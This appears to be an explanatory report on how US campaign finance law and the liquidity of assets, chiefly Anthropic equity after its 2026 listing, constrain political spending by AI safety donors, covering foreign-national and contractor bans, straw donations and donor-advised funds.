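Someone who isn't sure whether a plan is legal can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. The statute gives the agency 60 days to answer a complete request. If it approves the plan, the person who asked and anyone else whose plan is materially the same are protected from penalties for carrying it out in good faith. A candidate with a question shortly before an election can get an answer in 20 days, but a super PAC can't use that shorter deadline. To be sure of an answer by the June 23 primary, a super PAC would have had to submit a complete request by April 24, nearly seven weeks before Real Fight NYC existed.

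In 2026 the FEC couldn't have answered, because an opinion needs four votes and the agency had lacked a quorum since the spring of 2025. On the morning of December 7 it still had only two of its six commissioners, both Democrats. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) said they would probably be confirmed.

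Four commissioners would be just enough for the agency to act, but each opinion would need all four votes, so any one commissioner could block it. Greenwood notes that the agency often deadlocked along party lines even before it lost its quorum. It also has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, and about a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

Donors who take legal risks because of that backlog could still be penalized. A violation in June 2026 can lead to a civil penalty until June 2031, and the FEC may have a full set of commissioners by then. The Justice Department can also prosecute knowing and wilful violations without waiting for the FEC.

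None of this affects a donor who gives cash to an ordinary super PAC and keeps away from the campaign, because the law on that has been settled since 2010. It matters to someone who wants to try something new, such as an untested way for a super PAC and a campaign to use the same data. That person can spend months seeking an advisory opinion that may never come, act on a lawyer's advice without the protection an opinion gives, or drop that part of the plan. When a primary is a few weeks away, dropping it is usually the sensible choice.

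## Donors who are barred from electoral spending

A super PAC can accept $1 million in one transfer, but only from a donor who is legally allowed to give it. Foreign nationals may not spend money on American elections, either directly or through any organization. Companies and people with federal contracts may not spend on federal races. Nobody may give in someone else's name, so donors barred by either rule cannot legally pass their money through another person. These rules matter to AI safety donors because AI companies recruit abroad and sell to the government.

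The table shows what federal law allows, before any state restrictions.

| Donor | Federal elections, including super PACs | State and local candidates | Ballot measures | Lobbying, issue education and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen, at home or abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other foreign citizen, including anyone on a temporary visa | No | No | Yes | Yes |
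| Company with a federal contract | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. citizen employed by that company | Yes, with personal money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. citizen who personally holds a federal contract | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Foreign nationals

Federal law (52 U.S.C. 30121) forbids foreign nationals to contribute, "directly or indirectly", in connection with any federal, state or local election. It also forbids them to give to party committees or make independent expenditures. The ban covers foreign governments, companies and citizens. It does not cover permanent residents (green card holders), who may give on the same terms as U.S. citizens, or dual citizens of the United States and another country.

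People living in the United States on temporary work visas can't donate to candidates, even in local elections. The Supreme Court affirmed a ruling upholding this ban in January 2012, as State and Federal Communications reported. For example, an engineer who has worked at a San Francisco AI company for six years on such a visa can't give $25 to a city council candidate.

The ban on contributions from foreign nationals who aren't permanent residents reduces the hard money that a company's staff can give. Suppose 200 employees each want to give a congressional candidate the full $7,000. If all of them are eligible, the campaign receives $1.4 million, but if 60 are on temporary visas, it receives $980,000. Those employees can give once they become permanent residents, but that can take years, so a campaign can't count on it happening before an election.

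Donors cannot avoid the ban by giving through another organisation. The court in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, which the Supreme Court affirmed, read the ban as covering donations to outside groups that would use the money for candidates or express advocacy. A foreign citizen who gives to a 501(c)(4) group that funds super PACs should therefore restrict the gift in writing to other work.

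Foreign nationals also may not take part in an organisation's decisions about electoral spending. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) describes a U.S. subsidiary with four foreign directors on its board. The board put $50,000 of company money into a committee for political and charitable gifts and made its only other director the committee's sole member. That director alone chose the candidates, but the gifts were still illegal because the foreign directors had helped set up and fund the committee. If a safety group has a British board member without a green card, she should stay out of any vote on funding a super PAC, including the vote on its budget.

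Foreign nationals may still volunteer. The FEC has let them do unpaid design work for a PAC, and speak and ask for contributions at a candidate's events, as long as they don't help manage the campaign.

Americans who live abroad may give, but their gifts can take longer to clear. A foreign address, passport or bank account should prompt a campaign or PAC to ask about the donor's citizenship. If the recipient suspects that a gift is foreign, it has 10 days to return or deposit the money. If it deposits the money, it can't safely spend it until it confirms that the gift is legal. It must refund any gift it can't confirm within 30 days of receipt. A gift sent from London three weeks before a primary could therefore be held until after the election. The donor can avoid this delay by sending a copy of her current U.S. passport with the money, which satisfies the recipient's duty to ask.

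### Foreign money in ballot measures

Federal campaign finance law does not regulate spending on ballot measures, because the FEC and the courts treat them as votes on issues rather than candidates. Ballotpedia's *Twenty-five states weigh legislation on foreign funding in elections* (2026) notes that federal law allows even foreign governments to contribute to ballot measure campaigns.

States are increasingly barring foreign donors from spending on ballot measures. Ballotpedia's *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns* lists 19 states with bans, nine of them passed in 2025. California, where many AI companies are based, extended its older ban that year to individual foreign nationals. Iowa's governor approved a new ban on June 2, 2026, and the Nebraska Secretary of State's *Bill strengthening ban on foreign contributions to ballot question committees* (2026) announced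 much higher penalties under that state's existing ban.

Some of these laws also apply to American organisations that have taken foreign money for other purposes. Under Iowa's law, printed in the Iowa General Assembly's *Elections and Campaign Finance*, a donor to a ballot campaign must affirm that it has not knowingly accepted more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the previous four years. The text doesn't limit this to political money. If a British foundation gave a U.S. charity $150,000 for technical research in January 2025, the charity couldn't truthfully make that statement until January 2029. A donor that knowingly breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of $10,000 or three times its contribution, whichever is greater, so an unlawful gift of $50,000 could bring a $150,000 penalty.

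Arkansas and Missouri set the threshold at $10,000, which a charity with overseas supporters could easily exceed. A group that may want to support a ballot measure on AI needs to check the sources of its money well before the campaign begins.

A green card doesn't exempt donors from electoral spending bans in every state. Ohio's 2024 law covers permanent residents, and a federal appeals court voted two to one to let the state enforce it against them. The majority held that a state may keep all non-citizens out of its "process of democratic self-government". The dissenting judge saw no evidence that permanent residents were the source of the state's concerns.

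Courts have been more sceptical of rules aimed at companies with small foreign ownership stakes. In July 2025 another appeals court kept Maine from enforcing a ban on election spending by companies in which a foreign government owned as little as 5%. But a San José ordinance with ownership thresholds of 1% to 5% was still in force and unchallenged, according to Steptoe's *Steps to take as states expand foreign influence bans*. A company with overseas investors may therefore need to check local rules before it spends on a city election.

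### Federal contractors

Congress bars government contractors from giving in federal elections to keep them from buying government work with campaign money. The ban (52 U.S.C. 30119) covers gifts to candidates, parties and committees, and to "any person for any political purpose or use". The last phrase is broad enough to cover a gift made to a 501(c)(4) group for use in a federal race.

The ban on federal contractors can begin before a company has a contract, so even a company that bids and loses is barred while it bids. Under *Federal Contractors* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the ban starts when negotiations begin or when the agency sends out a request for proposals, whichever is earlier. It lasts until the contractor finishes the work or negotiations end, whichever is later.

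Even after *Citizens United*, federal contractors may not give to super PACs or pay for independent expenditures, as the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) explains. The full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban in *Wagner v. FEC*, according to the FEC (2015). However, the three contractors who sued were individuals, and Pillsbury's *DC Circuit Upholds 44-Year-Old Ban* points out that the court did not decide whether Congress may stop corporate contractors from giving, or stop any contractor from funding super PACs. A company could sue over those questions, but it probably wouldn't get a ruling before the election it cared about.

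The company's shareholders, officers and employees may all give their own money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026, and five other employees gave it more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A contractor may also pay the running costs of an employee-funded PAC such as AnthroPAC.

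People who sign federal contracts in their own names can't give money to congressional candidates until those contracts end. A researcher who personally agrees to test AI models for a federal agency, for example, can't give a candidate $100 during the contract. Her spouse can, and so can someone who does the same testing as an employee of a contractor.

Taft's *Contractor Campaign Contributions Post-Citizens United* explains that a parent company may be able to give when its subsidiary can't, because the FEC has treated them as separate entities. This separation doesn't help a company that signs its own government contracts.

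Opinions differ on how strictly the ban on contractors is enforced. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises them, writes in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) that regulators and courts enforce it strictly. Craig Holman of the watchdog Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner, for *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, that enforcement is rare even in clear cases, and that none of his many complaints about indirect giving had led to action. The penalties reported so far fit Holman's account better. The FEC fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC. But a contractor whose business depends on the government's goodwill could also lose that goodwill.

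### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic was a federal contractor before it became a large political donor. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. That November, the New York Times reported that senior employees were discussing how the company could spend on politics, and that its executives would probably give to a new network led by the former congressman Brad Carson. The Washington Examiner then described how the company could get around the contractor ban by giving to the network's 501(c)(4) group, which could fund the super PACs without naming Anthropic. Holman said that earmarking a gift for the super PACs would still be illegal.

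On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group. In the announcement, Anthropic said the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It did not mention elections or any limit on how the group could use the money, though it complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organisations.

Journalists treated the gift as campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it the same way in its headline. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a super PAC spending $450,000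 to support Alex Bores as "backed by Anthropic".

In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether its donation to Public First Action complied with the contractor ban. A spokesperson said Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and had given only to support the group's mission of educating the public and promoting responsible AI. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had said so before.

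Anthropic had given nothing more by June 30, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. On July 21, Anthropic announced a second $20 million. This time it stated the restriction at once and described it more broadly, saying the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office".

The two announcements and the April statement give no reason for the restriction. The contractor ban would explain the limit on federal elections. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract, a newspaper had pointed out the problem before the first gift, and the company disclosed the restriction when a reporter asked about that law. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, so the explanation is still an inference.

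The ban does not apply to state or local elections, so it can't explain that part of the restriction. This matters in practice because Public First Action was supporting Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee in February. One guess is that the company wanted a simple rule that nobody could accuse it of breaking, and another is that it wanted to avoid dealing with differing state laws.

Anthropic may have tightened the restriction between April and July, or it may have described the same terms more fully in July. The April statement mentioned only federal elections, perhaps because the question was about federal law. But it also said that the gift was exclusively for the group's educational and policy mission, which could already have ruled out state races.

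Anthropic's status as a contractor became less certain during 2026, as the Trump administration tried to cut it off from federal work. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a judge blocked some of those measures in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. A company that hopes to win federal contracts again still has reason to act like a contractor, because the ban on contractors' electoral spending applies again as soon as it begins to negotiate.

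Transformer argued that the early confusion had helped Public First Action, because other donors and nervous politicians had more reason to side with a group that seemed to have a rich AI company funding its campaign spending. That is plausible, though nobody has measured it. The article's suggestion that the group might prove a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's campaign money looks weaker now, because the group raised $20 million in ten days in June without the company's help, and pro-safety super PACs outspent Leading the Future on the Bores race.

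In September, the Campaign Legal Center still listed Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that had together given over $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates". That phrase describes the personal gifts of Anthropic's executives better than the company's own. However, the restricted $40 million indirectly helps candidates by letting the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

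### Giving in another person's name

A donor who is over the limit, or who may not give at all, may not send the money to a campaign through a friend (52 U.S.C. 30122). The law prohibits the donor from giving in another person's name, the friend from knowingly letting their name be used, and the campaign from knowingly accepting the money.

Whether a contribution is a straw donation depends on whose money it is. An AI researcher may legally persuade 20 colleagues to give a candidate $3,500 each from their savings. If she promises to reimburse them, they become straw donors, as do employees whose company reimburses their contributions through a bonus. A deliberate violation involving $25,000 or more in a year can bring up to five years in prison, and eight straw contributions of $3,500 are enough to exceed that threshold.

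Sam Bankman-Fried's donations became the best-known example. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time was a major funder of work on AI risk and pandemic prevention. For the 2022 midterms, he gave about $27 million in his own name to Protect Our Future, a super PAC focused on pandemics. He could give that much because contribution limits do not apply to donations to super PACs.

Federal contribution limits did restrict what Sam Bankman-Fried could give to candidates and parties. Federal prosecutors said that he and his associates made more than 300 illegal contributions, either through straw donors or with corporate money. Alameda Research, a trading firm he controlled, sent money to two FTX executives, who donated it in their own names. Nishad Singh gave mainly to Democrats and Ryan Salame to Republicans. This was much quicker than finding hundreds of real donors, and it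 hid where the money came from.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, days after the election. Singh and Salame pleaded guilty the next year to conspiring to make unlawful contributions, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced Salame to seven and a half years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it. They used the donations in their fraud case against him instead, since much of the money had belonged to FTX's customers. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

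The theft accounts for most of that sentence, but the straw donations would have been illegal even if all the money had been his own. A donor in a hurry can make the same mistake on a small scale, for example by asking a junior colleague to donate the day before a primary and promising to reimburse them.

Contributing a foreign national's money in someone else's name violates two bans at once. The FEC describes a man who admitted to soliciting money from a foreign national and having it contributed in the name of a U.S. citizen, and who paid a civil penalty. Contractors' executives can also run into trouble over whose money is being given. Engel warns in Bloomberg Government that even modest administrative help from the company can lead regulators to treat an executive's personal contribution as the company's own.

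### What barred donors can still fund

Foreign nationals and contractors can pay for most work outside elections. According to the FEC, the *Bluman* court said that foreign citizens can still argue publicly about policy and pay for that advocacy. An engineer on a work visa can give a 501(c)(4) group $100,000 today to lobby on an AI bill, or give a charity the same amount to research how to test models.

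Issue advertising needs more care. In 1984 the FEC let a foreign national pay for broadcast advertisements about bias in the media because they mentioned no candidates, parties, officeholders or elections. An advertisement about the dangers of untested AI models could likewise avoid mentioning any of these. One that names a senator is riskier because, close to an election, it may count as an electioneering communication, which foreign nationals are barred from funding.

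Contractors have somewhat more freedom, because the FEC describes their ban as covering contributions and express advocacy. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) noted that Public First Action could still run issue advertisements after Anthropic's second gift. The group had just announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). Restricted money can pay for such work as long as the work isn't aimed at electing anyone.

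Companies can also lobby directly, and major AI companies' spending on lobbyists jumped in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. A foreign donor should take legal advice before lobbying, preferably before a bill reaches a vote, because the Foreign Agents Registration Act can require people who lobby on behalf of a foreign person or organisation to register with the Justice Department.

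## Whether safety donors' assets can be turned into political money quickly

A donor who can legally fund a super PAC still needs cash to do it. Much of the wealth behind AI safety is in Anthropic shares, which began trading on November 19, 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections. Other large holdings belong to foundations and donor-advised funds (DAFs), which can't legally spend money on elections, even if they sell their assets quickly.

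### What Anthropic's staff have promised to charity

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though early employees must have far more than recent ones. Employees can decide what their shares will fund until they give them away or make a binding promise to do so.

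Many employees have made such a promise, because Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part. Early recruits could pledge up to half of their equity, with the company adding three shares for each one pledged. The company has offered later recruits a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of theirs.

The match applies only to gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, so employees who give to political groups instead forgo it. An early employee who pledges $1 million of shares produces $4 million for charity and gets a tax deduction. If she sold those shares and gave the proceeds to a super PAC, it would receive about $629,000 after tax at California's top rates. She would favor the super PAC only if she thought a political dollar did more than six times as much good as a charitable one. For a newer employee,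 the threshold is just over three times.

The pledge binds employees before they transfer any shares. In early 2026, staff reportedly still held nearly all of the stock they had pledged, but they could no longer lawfully redirect it to a candidate or a 501(c)(4) group. The gift is also irrevocable once the shares reach a donor-advised fund. One employee who pledged half of their equity has since said publicly that this may have been a mistake, because political giving might be worth more than the match and the tax savings.

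Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match. At the listing price of $83, the pledged shares are worth about $20 billion, less than a tenth of the $232 billion that staff reportedly hold. Most staff equity therefore still seems to be available for other uses. The unpledged proportion is probably lower among safety donors, since the employees who care most about giving had the most reason to pledge the maximum.

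Anthropic also makes its matching donations in stock. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's figures for prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its giving. So even a charity that can lawfully use the money has to wait until someone sells the shares.

### The founders' pledge and the company's fund

The seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth are much less binding. In its listing documents, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

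At the listing price, the 80% of their stake that the founders have pledged is worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Their whole stake is therefore worth about $140 billion, of which $28 billion is not pledged. One per cent of the unpledged part, $280 million, is well above the $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center counted in political gifts from AI companies and investors.

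Founders can legally use their shares for political spending, including shares covered by the 80% pledge, unless a separate binding commitment restricts them. People who took the pledge to mean charity might object if a founder gave pledged money to a super PAC, but the founder could avoid that objection by using the unpledged 20%.

Anthropic also owns some of its own shares through the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October. The fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by 50% from a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, so the next addition could come at $124.50.

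The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and that legal form alone doesn't make its money charitable. But any political gift from the fund would be a gift from Anthropic, subject to the same legal restrictions. Anthropic presents the fund as a source of charitable giving and has announced no timetable for payments. In an emergency, the company could more easily use its ordinary cash. It received $91.6 billion from the listing, and it had already given $40 million to Public First Action before then.

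### Selling shares before the listing

Until November, Anthropic staff couldn't sell their shares freely or give them to a political group. In May, the company warned that any transfer without its board's approval was void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). A 501(c)(4) group that accepted shares without that approval might not have owned them.

Anthropic's board did approve one large sale in 2026, a tender offer that opened in late February and let current and former employees sell shares to approved buyers. Transformer reported a maximum of $6 billion. Staff reportedly sold about $5 billion, with a limit of $10 million each before tax, which implies at least 500 sellers. Someone who sold the full $10 million and paid tax at the top California rates on long-term gains kept about $6.3 million.

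Their DAFs reportedly sold another $250 million of stock. That money could go to charities immediately but could not be used for elections. The personal proceeds could be used for either, and they reportedly arrived around the end of March, nearly three months before the New York primary. Several Anthropic employees made large gifts to super PACs in May. The timing is consistent with stock sales having funded those gifts, although people this well paid could have made some of them without selling stock.

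Known gifts by Anthropic staff to super PACs and federal campaigns for the 2026 elections total at least $4.6 million, about a thousandth of the $5 billion they raised in the tender offer. Some may have given more to 501(c)(4) groups, which don't have to name their donors. Still, if only a small part of the $5 billion went to politics, a shortage of cash can't be the main reason staff didn't give more after March. Many presumably had other plans for the money, and those on temporary visas couldn't legally spend any of it on elections.

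### The lock-up after the listing

Insiders received only a small part of the cash from the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders sold 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering, for just under $2 billion before fees. Other insiders had to wait for the end of the lock-up, a contractual period during which insiders may not sell most of their shares.

Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates and share counts through the annual results, and the final dates follow from the limits that Canelakes reports.

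| Date | What becomes available |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders |
| December 15 | Up to 303 million shares |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million shares |
| January 19 | Up to 353 million shares |
| February 2 | Up to 353 million shares |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion shares |
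| May 17 at the latest | The remaining shares of most holders |
| November 18, 2027 at the latest | The founders' remaining shares |

Further releases follow each set of results, about two weeks apart. Most holders' lock-up can end before May 17 if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results early enough. The founders can sell some of their shares around the same time, and their lock-up can end early after the third-quarter results.

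The first release let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, 2026). More exactly, the cap was 10% of everything this group held under lock-up (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the 315 million shares were worth $30.6 billion. After tax, a thousandth of that would have been enough to match the $19 million that pro-safety super PACs spent supporting Alex Bores.

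It is less clear how much staff can sell from December to February. The releases in those months cover locked shares generally, which may mostly belong to outside investors. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring, which suggests that staff hold only a small part of the shares released before then.

These dates are more of a problem for legislation than for elections. If Congress takes up an AI bill in January 2027, most of the staff's wealth will still be locked. Even the founders will be free to sell more than a month before the first presidential primaries of 2028.

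### When a released share still can't be sold

Listed companies usually bar staff from trading company shares from around the end of each quarter until a day or two after they publish results. If Anthropic does the same, an employee might be unable to sell shares released in January until the 2026 results come out. Federal law also forbids trading on important information that a company hasn't published, so an employee who knows that Anthropic is about to release a much stronger model may have to wait for the announcement before selling. The wait could come at a bad time for political giving, because a startling new model can lead Congress to take up AI policy.

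An employee can avoid much of this delay by adopting a written trading plan while she has no inside information. The plan sets the sales or a formula for them, and her broker carries them out even when staff can't otherwise trade. Federal rules make ordinary employees wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days, which would take up most of a short political window.

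Donating locked shares doesn't speed up political spending either. Companies sometimes let insiders give away locked shares if the recipient accepts the same lock-up, but a 501(c)(4) group couldn't sell the shares to pay a lobbyist until the lock-up ended. Pollard reports that many staff can't give away most of their shares before spring, which suggests that Anthropic's terms are at least that strict. A donor with enough savings can spend those first and replace them by selling shares once the lock-up ends.

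### An employee with $10 million in shares

Suppose an American employee in California owns $10 million of Anthropic shares at the listing price and has separately pledged other shares to her DAF. Her own shares cost her almost nothing, and she has held them for more than a year. Assume the price stays at $83, she can sell 10% in the first week, and she pays 37.1% of her gains in federal and state tax. The table's second and third columns show alternative uses of the same shares.

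| Time since listing | Total cash for a super PAC, after tax | Total she could give as stock to a 501(c)(4) group for lobbying | From her DAF for elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $629,000 | $1 million | None |
| Six months | $6.29 million | $10 million | None |
| One year | $6.29 million | $10 million | None |

Her first-week cash is a large sum for a House primary, about half of what DREAM NYC had raised by early June. After six months she has ten times as much, and waiting another six months adds nothing unless the share price rises or she receives more stock. A founder would still benefit from waiting those extra six months, because some of the founders' shares stay locked until autumn 2027.

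She could spend more than $629,000 in the first week, because the tax on a November sale isn't normally due until the following April. If she gave the whole $1 million to a super PAC, she would need another $371,000 by April to pay the tax. Most of her shares might still be locked in mid-April, so she should do this only if she has other savings.

Changes in the share price affect how much she ends up with more than the tax date does. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23. She would end up with about $3.5 million in total if the price were $41.50 when she could sell her remaining shares, and about $12 million if it were $166. Anyone who promises a campaign group a fixed amount for next spring is therefore taking a large risk.

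She would also have less if her shares came from stock units, a common form of pay at technology companies. The law taxes stock units as wages when the employee receives the shares, at a combined top rate of more than 50% in California, so she would keep less than $5 million out of $10 million.

Her donor-advised fund could be much bigger than her political budget. If she joined early and pledged half of a $20 million holding, the company would add $30 million to her $10 million. She could then recommend $40 million in grants to charities, but could give at most $6.29 million to a super PAC.

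### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving is partly an adviser, so whether it can make political grants depends on whose money it is directing. Money in Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up, is charitable, so it can fund a 501(c)(4) group's research but not its lobbying or electoral work.

Coefficient also runs funds that several donors can join and, according to Transformer, seeks people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. An Anthropic employee could join one of these funds by recommending a grant from her DAF. That would save her the work of choosing charities, but the money would still be subject to the DAF's restrictions.

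The couple's personal wealth is more flexible. Transformer's figures imply that Moskovitz was worth roughly $10 billion in March. He could give whatever he still owns himself to a 501(c)(4) group or a super PAC without involving Coefficient. If it is in listed shares or cash, he could do so within days, subject to the usual limits on insiders. His name on an FEC report could still make people associate the gift with Coefficient.

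Moskovitz and Tuna have given up personal control of their early investment in Anthropic, which might have been very useful for political spending. In 2025 they transferred the stake to a nonprofit they haven't identified. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard. If the nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) charity, the stake can never fund electoral work. If it is a 501(c)(4) group, the stake could fund unlimited lobbying and some electoral work once the lock-up ends. The choice of recipient could therefore matter more to AI politics than most of the gifts donors have disclosed.

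The transfer also shows that concern for reputation can limit what a donor is willing to do with money. Coefficient faces a related difficulty because it provides so much of the field's funding. It has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of that funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused it of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If Coefficient or Moskovitz also became the main source of the field's campaign money, opponents could more easily portray the movement as one billionaire's project.

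Coefficient can make large grants, but campaign money would have to come from elsewhere. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that funds global health work, to $1 billion. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster. That growth could help charities that lobby.

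### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more basic problem with elections because its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian. Unless he is also a U.S. citizen or permanent resident, the ban on foreign nationals prevents him from paying for electoral work, even with money that has never entered a charity. He could still pay for lobbying.

The fund's grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn has said that how much he can give depends on his available cash and the price of cryptocurrency, and that about half of his philanthropy happens outside the fund. The fund makes its regular grants in rounds, combining several evaluators' estimates of the value of each extra dollar. This process suits a charity planning next year's budget better than one trying to stop a newly proposed amendment. Tallinn was also an early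 investor in Anthropic, so part of his wealth is probably tied up until the same lock-up ends.

### Holding assets that rise with AI progress

Tallinn has described his approach roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He notes that his giving rises with his net worth, and he thinks it is needed more if AI progresses faster. Investors call this mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse.

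An example shows why a donor might hold an AI-heavy portfolio. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A balanced portfolio will be worth $10 million either way, while an AI-heavy one will be worth $18 million if progress is fast and $2 million if it is slow. Both average $10 million. If each dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the expected good is (10 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 2 = 20 for the balanced portfolio and (18 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 2 = 28 for the AI-heavy one. The AI-heavy portfolio does 40% more expected good with the same expected wealth.

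Anthropic's founders have seen a much larger rise. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each was worth $3.7 billion, which put 80% of their combined wealth at about $21 billion. By the time of the listing, that 80% was worth $112 billion. The January estimate was already out of date because investors were discussing a price nearly double the one it used, but most of the increase came later.

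An asset is no use to the donor for elections if it is held somewhere that can't fund them. The table assumes fast progress, in which stock that cost $10 million is now worth $18 million, and uses the same California tax rates as before.

| Who owns the stock | Tax on selling it | Most that can go to elections |
|---|---|---|
| The donor | About $3 million | About $15 million |
| A 501(c)(4) group with no other funds, selling the year before it spends | None | Just under $9 million |
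| A private foundation or DAF | Little or none | None |

A foundation or DAF pays the least tax and ends up with the most money, but none of it can support a candidate. A donor who had kept the balanced portfolio in a personal account would have $10 million available for the same election. Growth in charitable money also adds little lobbying, because section 501(h) caps a charity's lobbying spending at $1 million a year, however much its donors' DAFs hold.

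Mission hedging has weaknesses even when the donor owns the stock personally, because opponents of AI regulation, such as Leading the Future's donors, also hold assets that rise in value with AI. If a boom doubles the money on both sides of a race, safety donors may gain little advantage. Hedging should work better for, say, a policy campaign that nobody is paying to oppose.

AI stocks may also fall just when a donor wants to sell. A serious accident could make Congress willing to regulate AI and frighten investors in the same week. A strict bill that seemed likely to pass could also frighten investors, leaving a donor whose whole political budget is in Anthropic stock with less to spend on supporting it.

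### Exchanging charitable money for flexible money

Donors whose gains are already in a DAF might try to exchange them for someone else's unrestricted money. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when Anthropic was worth $60 billion, describes a charitable version of this exchange. In its example, an employee wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but can't sell her stock. She puts $25,000 of shares into a system resembling a DAF, and Anthropic's match brings the total to $100,000. Another donor gives MATS $100,000 in cash and takes over the financial interest in the shares, which he can later use for his own charitable giving.

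MATS gets its money immediately, and the second donor gets an investment in AI, which could have been a very good one. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, 25 times the earlier valuation, though new shares issued since then would have reduced his return.

In a political version, the second donor would give $100,000 of his own cash to a super PAC the employee favours. Later, the employee would recommend a $100,000 grant from her DAF to a charity he would otherwise have funded. Neither would need to sell shares before the election, and no charitable money would go to the super PAC.

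Exchanging a grant from one donor's donor-advised fund (DAF) for another donor's political contribution carries considerable legal and practical risks. The DAF donor can only recommend the grant, so the other donor can't be sure that it will happen. Tax law penalises a DAF donor who gets more than an incidental benefit from a grant, and the IRS might say that she had used the grant to pay for a political favour. If she promises the grant in return for his contribution, the FEC might also ask whether he was really giving on his own behalf. Two donors who already share priorities could avoid a bargain. The one with flexible money could concentrate on politics while the one with a large DAF supported charities, with neither owing the other anything.

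## How fast money moved in the political fights of 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, Congress has considered three times whether to stop states from regulating AI. Such a federal law would preempt state laws, meaning it would override them. Preemption matters to safety donors because states have passed most of the country's rules on advanced AI. The three fights lasted about seven weeks, two weeks and most of a year, and the last overlapped with the midterm campaign.

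### The budget bill: seven weeks

In May 2025, House Republicans put a clause in their budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules restrict what such a bill may contain, but the Senate's parliamentarian concluded that Senator Ted Cruz's version of the clause complied, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Opponents therefore needed votes to remove the clause.

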